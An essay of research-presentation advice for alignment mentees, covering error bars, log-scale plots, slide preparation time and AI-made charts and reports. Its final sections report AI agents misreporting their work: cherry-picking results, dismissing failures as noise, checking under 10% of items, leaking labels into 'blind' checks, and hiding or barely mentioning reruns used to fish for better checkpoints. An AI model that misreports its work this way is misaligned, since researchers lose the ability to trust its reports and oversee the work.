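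The simple average with its usual standard error suits generalised accuracy, but gives unnecessarily wide intervals for benchmark accuracy. Most claims about sycophancy concern generalised accuracy, because they are about how a model treats users beyond the 200 questions tested. A mentee who reruns the same 200 questions and gets the same answer has confirmed only a claim about those questions. Keller and colleagues also propose more complex statistical models that can narrow the intervals but require extra assumptions. A weekly meeting probably doesn't need these models, but the mentee can still say which kind of accuracy the error bar describes.

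### Logarithmic axes

For experiments that vary the amount of data, Chua and Hughes suggest trying a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples. If the measure is accuracy, they recommend plotting −log(accuracy) on the vertical axis. Accuracy can't rise above 100%, so its curve eventually flattens, but −log(accuracy) can keep shrinking towards zero by the same factor at each step.

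Suppose a model's accuracy is 37% after training on 1,000 examples, 61% after 10,000 and 78% after 100,000. On an ordinary axis, the gains shrink from 24 points to 17, and a mentor might conclude that more data will soon stop helping. But −ln(accuracy) is about 1, 0.5 and 0.25, halving with each tenfold increase in data, so the points form a straight line on a log-log plot. If the line continues, a million examples would give 0.125, or an accuracy of 88%. The mentor can then decide whether another 10 points are worth ten times the data.

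If the 78% comes from 200 questions, its error bar runs from about 72% to 84%, or from 0.33 down to 0.18 on the transformed scale. That range is almost a factor of two, as large as the step from one point to the next. With error bars this wide, three points could appear to form a straight line by chance, so a mentee should test on more questions, or add a fourth amount of data, before asking for the computing power to train on a million examples.

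## How long to spend on slides, and what AI tools change

Chua and Hughes report that Chua's early slide decks took him one to two days each, falling to half a day with practice. At one deck per five-day week, that is 20% to 40% of a mentee's time at first and 10% later. If a MATS fellow spent a day and a half on each of the first four decks and half a day on each of the other eight, slides would take up 10 of the programme's 60 working days.

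Chua thinks the time was well spent, partly because experiments only matter if other people understand them. He also found that making slides improved his experiments. While working on a deck, he would notice that he needed more samples because his error bars were wide, or that he had to build a missing control.

### Finding the fault before the meeting

Drafting slides is more useful when the mentee finds faults early enough to fix them before the meeting. Suppose a mentee has meetings on Thursdays, drafts a sycophancy chart on Tuesday, and notices that it has no bar for ordinary extra training. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez advises keeping frequent experiments under about 16 hours so they can run overnight. An experiment that short could supply the missing bar on Wednesday. If the mentor is the first to notice, the group can't properly discuss the result until the following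 Thursday.

The mentee has other work to do in the meantime, so the delay doesn't waste a whole week. If it wastes one day, a weekly deck that takes half a day to make has to prevent one delay every two weeks to save as much time as it takes. A deck that takes two days would have to prevent two delays every week, which is hard to believe. Chua's early decks therefore make more sense as practice for the later ones.

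His account is also one researcher's recollection, with no comparison to weeks without slides. Some of the benefit probably comes from just drawing a chart, which takes much less than half a day. A mentee who plots each result with its error bar as soon as it arrives will notice a wide error bar without making slides. A missing control is easier to overlook, because a chart of "before" and "after" looks complete. It is more obvious when the mentee has to write "The new training reduced sycophancy" above the chart and expects someone to question it.

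### An hour to save five minutes

The commenter who recommended error bars on differences also wrote that crummy slides are fine, and that mentees shouldn't waste an hour to save their audience five minutes. If everyone's time is equally valuable, the hour breaks even with twelve listeners. With only one listener, it breaks even if that person's time is worth twelve times the mentee's. Chua's figures look much worse by this measure:

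| Preparation time | Share of a 40-hour week | Listeners needed to break even, if each saves five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes (Perez, for a simple agenda) | 0.4% | 2 |
| 1 hour (Perez, when there is a lot to explain or plot) | 2.5% | 12 |
| Half a day (Chua, with practice) | 10% | 48 |
| 1 day (Chua, at first) | 20% | 96 |
| 2 days (Chua, at first) | 40% | 192 |

A good deck might save more than five minutes. But even if half a day of preparation saved a single mentor 30 minutes, the mentor's time would have to be worth eight times the mentee's to justify the effort.

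The calculation counts the five minutes as a benefit to the audience, but in a mentor meeting most of that benefit goes to the mentee, because the mentor rarely leaves early and instead spends the time on the next question about the same project. If a confusing chart wastes five minutes of a 30-minute meeting, fixing it raises the useful time from 25 minutes to 30. A mentee who gets half an hour with the mentor each week might reasonably spend an hour on that fix. Few would spend two days, so Chua's case has to rest on better experiments as well as saved time.

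The commenter's rule is still a good way to decide what to cut. Spending an hour aligning boxes and matching colours will save the mentor a few minutes at best, whereas using that time to read the model's outputs may change the result. The commenter also recommends showing real outputs, so they are objecting to polish, not to careful presentation of evidence.

### Perez's figures

Perez's view is closer to the commenter's than to Chua's. He writes that thinking through an agenda can take as little as 5 to 10 minutes, or up to about an hour if the meeting is short and the mentee has a lot to explain or plot. He also gives rough weights to the qualities he looks for in collaborators. Getting ideas to work quickly counts for 70%, driving the project's direction for 20%, communicating clearly for only 5%, and other qualities, such as being a good teammate, for the last 5%. Hughes repeated the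 70% figure in *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows*, less than two weeks after the post on slides.

Perez's weights rate the importance of skills, and Perez says they depend on a person's role. A weight of five per cent therefore doesn't mean spending two hours of a 40-hour week, which is half of what Chua's later decks took. Some of Chua's slide-making also belongs in Perez's other categories. For example, noticing a missing control is part of running the right version of an experiment, which Perez counts under direction.

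The two estimates also cover different work. Perez's is for an agenda, and his mentees may already have most of their plots from the week's updates. Chua's covers the whole deck and apparently some of the thinking that led to new experiments. Chua worked under Evans, who may have wanted more polished slides. A new mentee can find out what their mentor needs by showing them a plain deck in the first week and asking what was hard to follow.

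### A friend with the same mentor

Chua had a friend review his early slides, and found this especially useful when the friend had the same mentor. Someone who hasn't run the experiment will more easily notice undefined terms. If the friend asks what "biased accuracy" means, the deck needs a slide to explain it. A close collaborator could predict the mentor's questions just as well, but might no longer notice the undefined terms.

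The review takes little time if two mentees swap decks and spend 15 minutes each. Its main weakness is that the friend may share the mentor's blind spots. If their mentor never asks about random seeds, the friend probably won't either.

AI models can now do part of the work of reviewing slides. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, describes a Harvard working paper on reviews of unpublished research papers. Former journal editors and an AI judge preferred the AI-written reviews to those of well-paid human experts in the large majority of cases. A model that can review a whole paper can probably find an undefined term on a slide. It needs notes from earlier meetings to account for the mentor's habits. The mentee should also start a new session and provide no information about the experiment beyond the slides, because an agent that ran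 the experiment already has context that the mentor lacks.

### Slides and written reports in 2026

A MATS fellow presented in Google Slides every week from January to March 2026. At each meeting, the fellow and a teammate had just under an hour to show their experiments, discuss the results and plan the next week. They largely followed online advice about slides, and the fellow later picked out three tips as worthwhile and easy to apply, all of which match Chua and Hughes's advice. The tips were keeping one deck with the new slides at the front, spreading the material over many slides instead of crowding a few, and including an appendix of example prompts and training data.

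The fellow recommends "dozens" of slides. In a meeting of that length, 24 slides would get a little over two minutes each, which is manageable if each one makes a single point. The fellow valued the mentors' precise feedback, but sometimes learned at the meeting that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. Sending the mentor a draft slide before starting the work might have saved that day, which better slides at the meeting couldn't have done.

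Perez's second choice, a document of results, has become easier to produce because AI agents can write most of it. In July 2026, another empirical researcher described on LessWrong a workflow built around short reports, each about a single experiment. The researcher explains the idea to an agent, which runs the experiment on a rented computer and writes the report. The report gives the result first, then enough detail to show what the agent did, then an interpretation. It also includes limitations and instructions for repeating the experiment, so the researcher can still understand the report months later.

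Such a write-up suits a co-mentor who missed the meeting. In the meeting, slides make it easier to keep everyone looking at the same chart. A mentee can combine the two by putting the chart and a shortened prompt on a slide and linking to the write-up, which then replaces most of the backup slides. A write-up of one experiment may not mention the others, so if it covers the best of ten setups, it needs the same "best of ten" note as the slide.

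The researcher says that reviewing the agents' work takes the most time. This changes the argument over whether to spend an hour or five minutes on slides. If an agent can draw a tidy chart in a few minutes, the mentee no longer has to choose between crummy slides and an afternoon spent making better ones, but may still spend the afternoon checking whether the chart is right.

### Mistakes in AI-made charts and reports

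The MATS fellow had Claude write the code for all plots and liked its interactive charts, but Claude was much worse at handling evidence. When an evaluation succeeded in two cases out of four, Claude might dismiss the two failures as noise, even though the Wilson interval for two out of four runs from 15% to 85% and the data supported almost no conclusion. Claude also cherry-picked results and made trivial successes more prominent than problems. For example, it might put a green tick next to a dataset's having 500 rows and play down that the rows contained no responses.

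Some of Claude's checks were invalid or incomplete. When the fellow asked it to have other agents look at a dataset "blind" and guess which behaviour it showed, Claude often put the behaviour in the file name, such as "examples of sycophancy". On repetitive tasks, such as reading 150 responses for signs of sycophancy, it often checked fewer than 10% of the items. A mentor who saw only "dataset checked" on a backup slide would assume Claude had read all 150.

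Several newer versions of Claude have since replaced the ones the fellow used. Hong, Burnham and Bye report in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that AI-generated basic charts have improved enough for the research group Epoch AI to partly automate them. Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on the first attempt. But when they gave it many examples of Epoch's style and asked it to design a graphic, it made a chart cluttered with too much information.

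Hong and colleagues also found a more serious error, which good design would have hidden. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it set too short a limit on the tested models' responses, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A model that is right 80% of the time when it answers would score only 62% if 22% of its answers were missing and counted as wrong. The bar for 62% would look normal, and a larger sample would narrow its error bar without correcting the score.

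Agents can also recreate the "best of ten" problem by hiding how many attempts they made. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a better training method. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, which made a good score by luck more likely. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and only for some measures, while GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention its own.

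Epoch AI's newer tests suggest AI still has difficulty selecting the takeaway. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch's work, and none met the standard for employees. In research tasks, the models struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is another reason not to let the agent that made a deck be its only reviewer.

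### When an agent makes the slides

An agent can provide some of the benefits Chua describes. It can add error bars to every chart and warn the mentee when the margin of error is larger than the effect. It can also suggest missing controls, though the mentee still has to judge whether they rule out the most plausible alternative explanations. A clear, correct chart saves the mentor the same amount of time whether an agent or the mentee made it.

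The mentee can check a lot quickly by reading randomly chosen outputs. If 22% of them are blank, as in GPT-6 Astra's pilot, the chance of seeing no blanks among 20 is 0.78^20, or about 0.7%. But a sample of 20 will miss a fault that affects 2% of outputs about two thirds of the time. For the result on the main slide, the mentee can also ask for one short script that reproduces it from start to finish. The researcher who works with write-ups does this for complex experiments, but doesn't try to verify everything, because most exploratory results don't matter later. A result that will decide next week's work is worth checking this way before the meeting.

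Making slides by hand also forces mentees to understand their own experiments, and this benefit is the easiest to lose. The MATS fellow settled on running two experiments at a time with Claude. When the fellow tried four, all of them had critical logical flaws, because the fellow couldn't keep enough of the details in mind to supervise them. An agent could still have produced four neat decks. A mentee can guard against this by writing the slide titles and proposed next steps before reading the agent's summary. If the two versions disagree, the mentee can investigate before the mentor asks about it.
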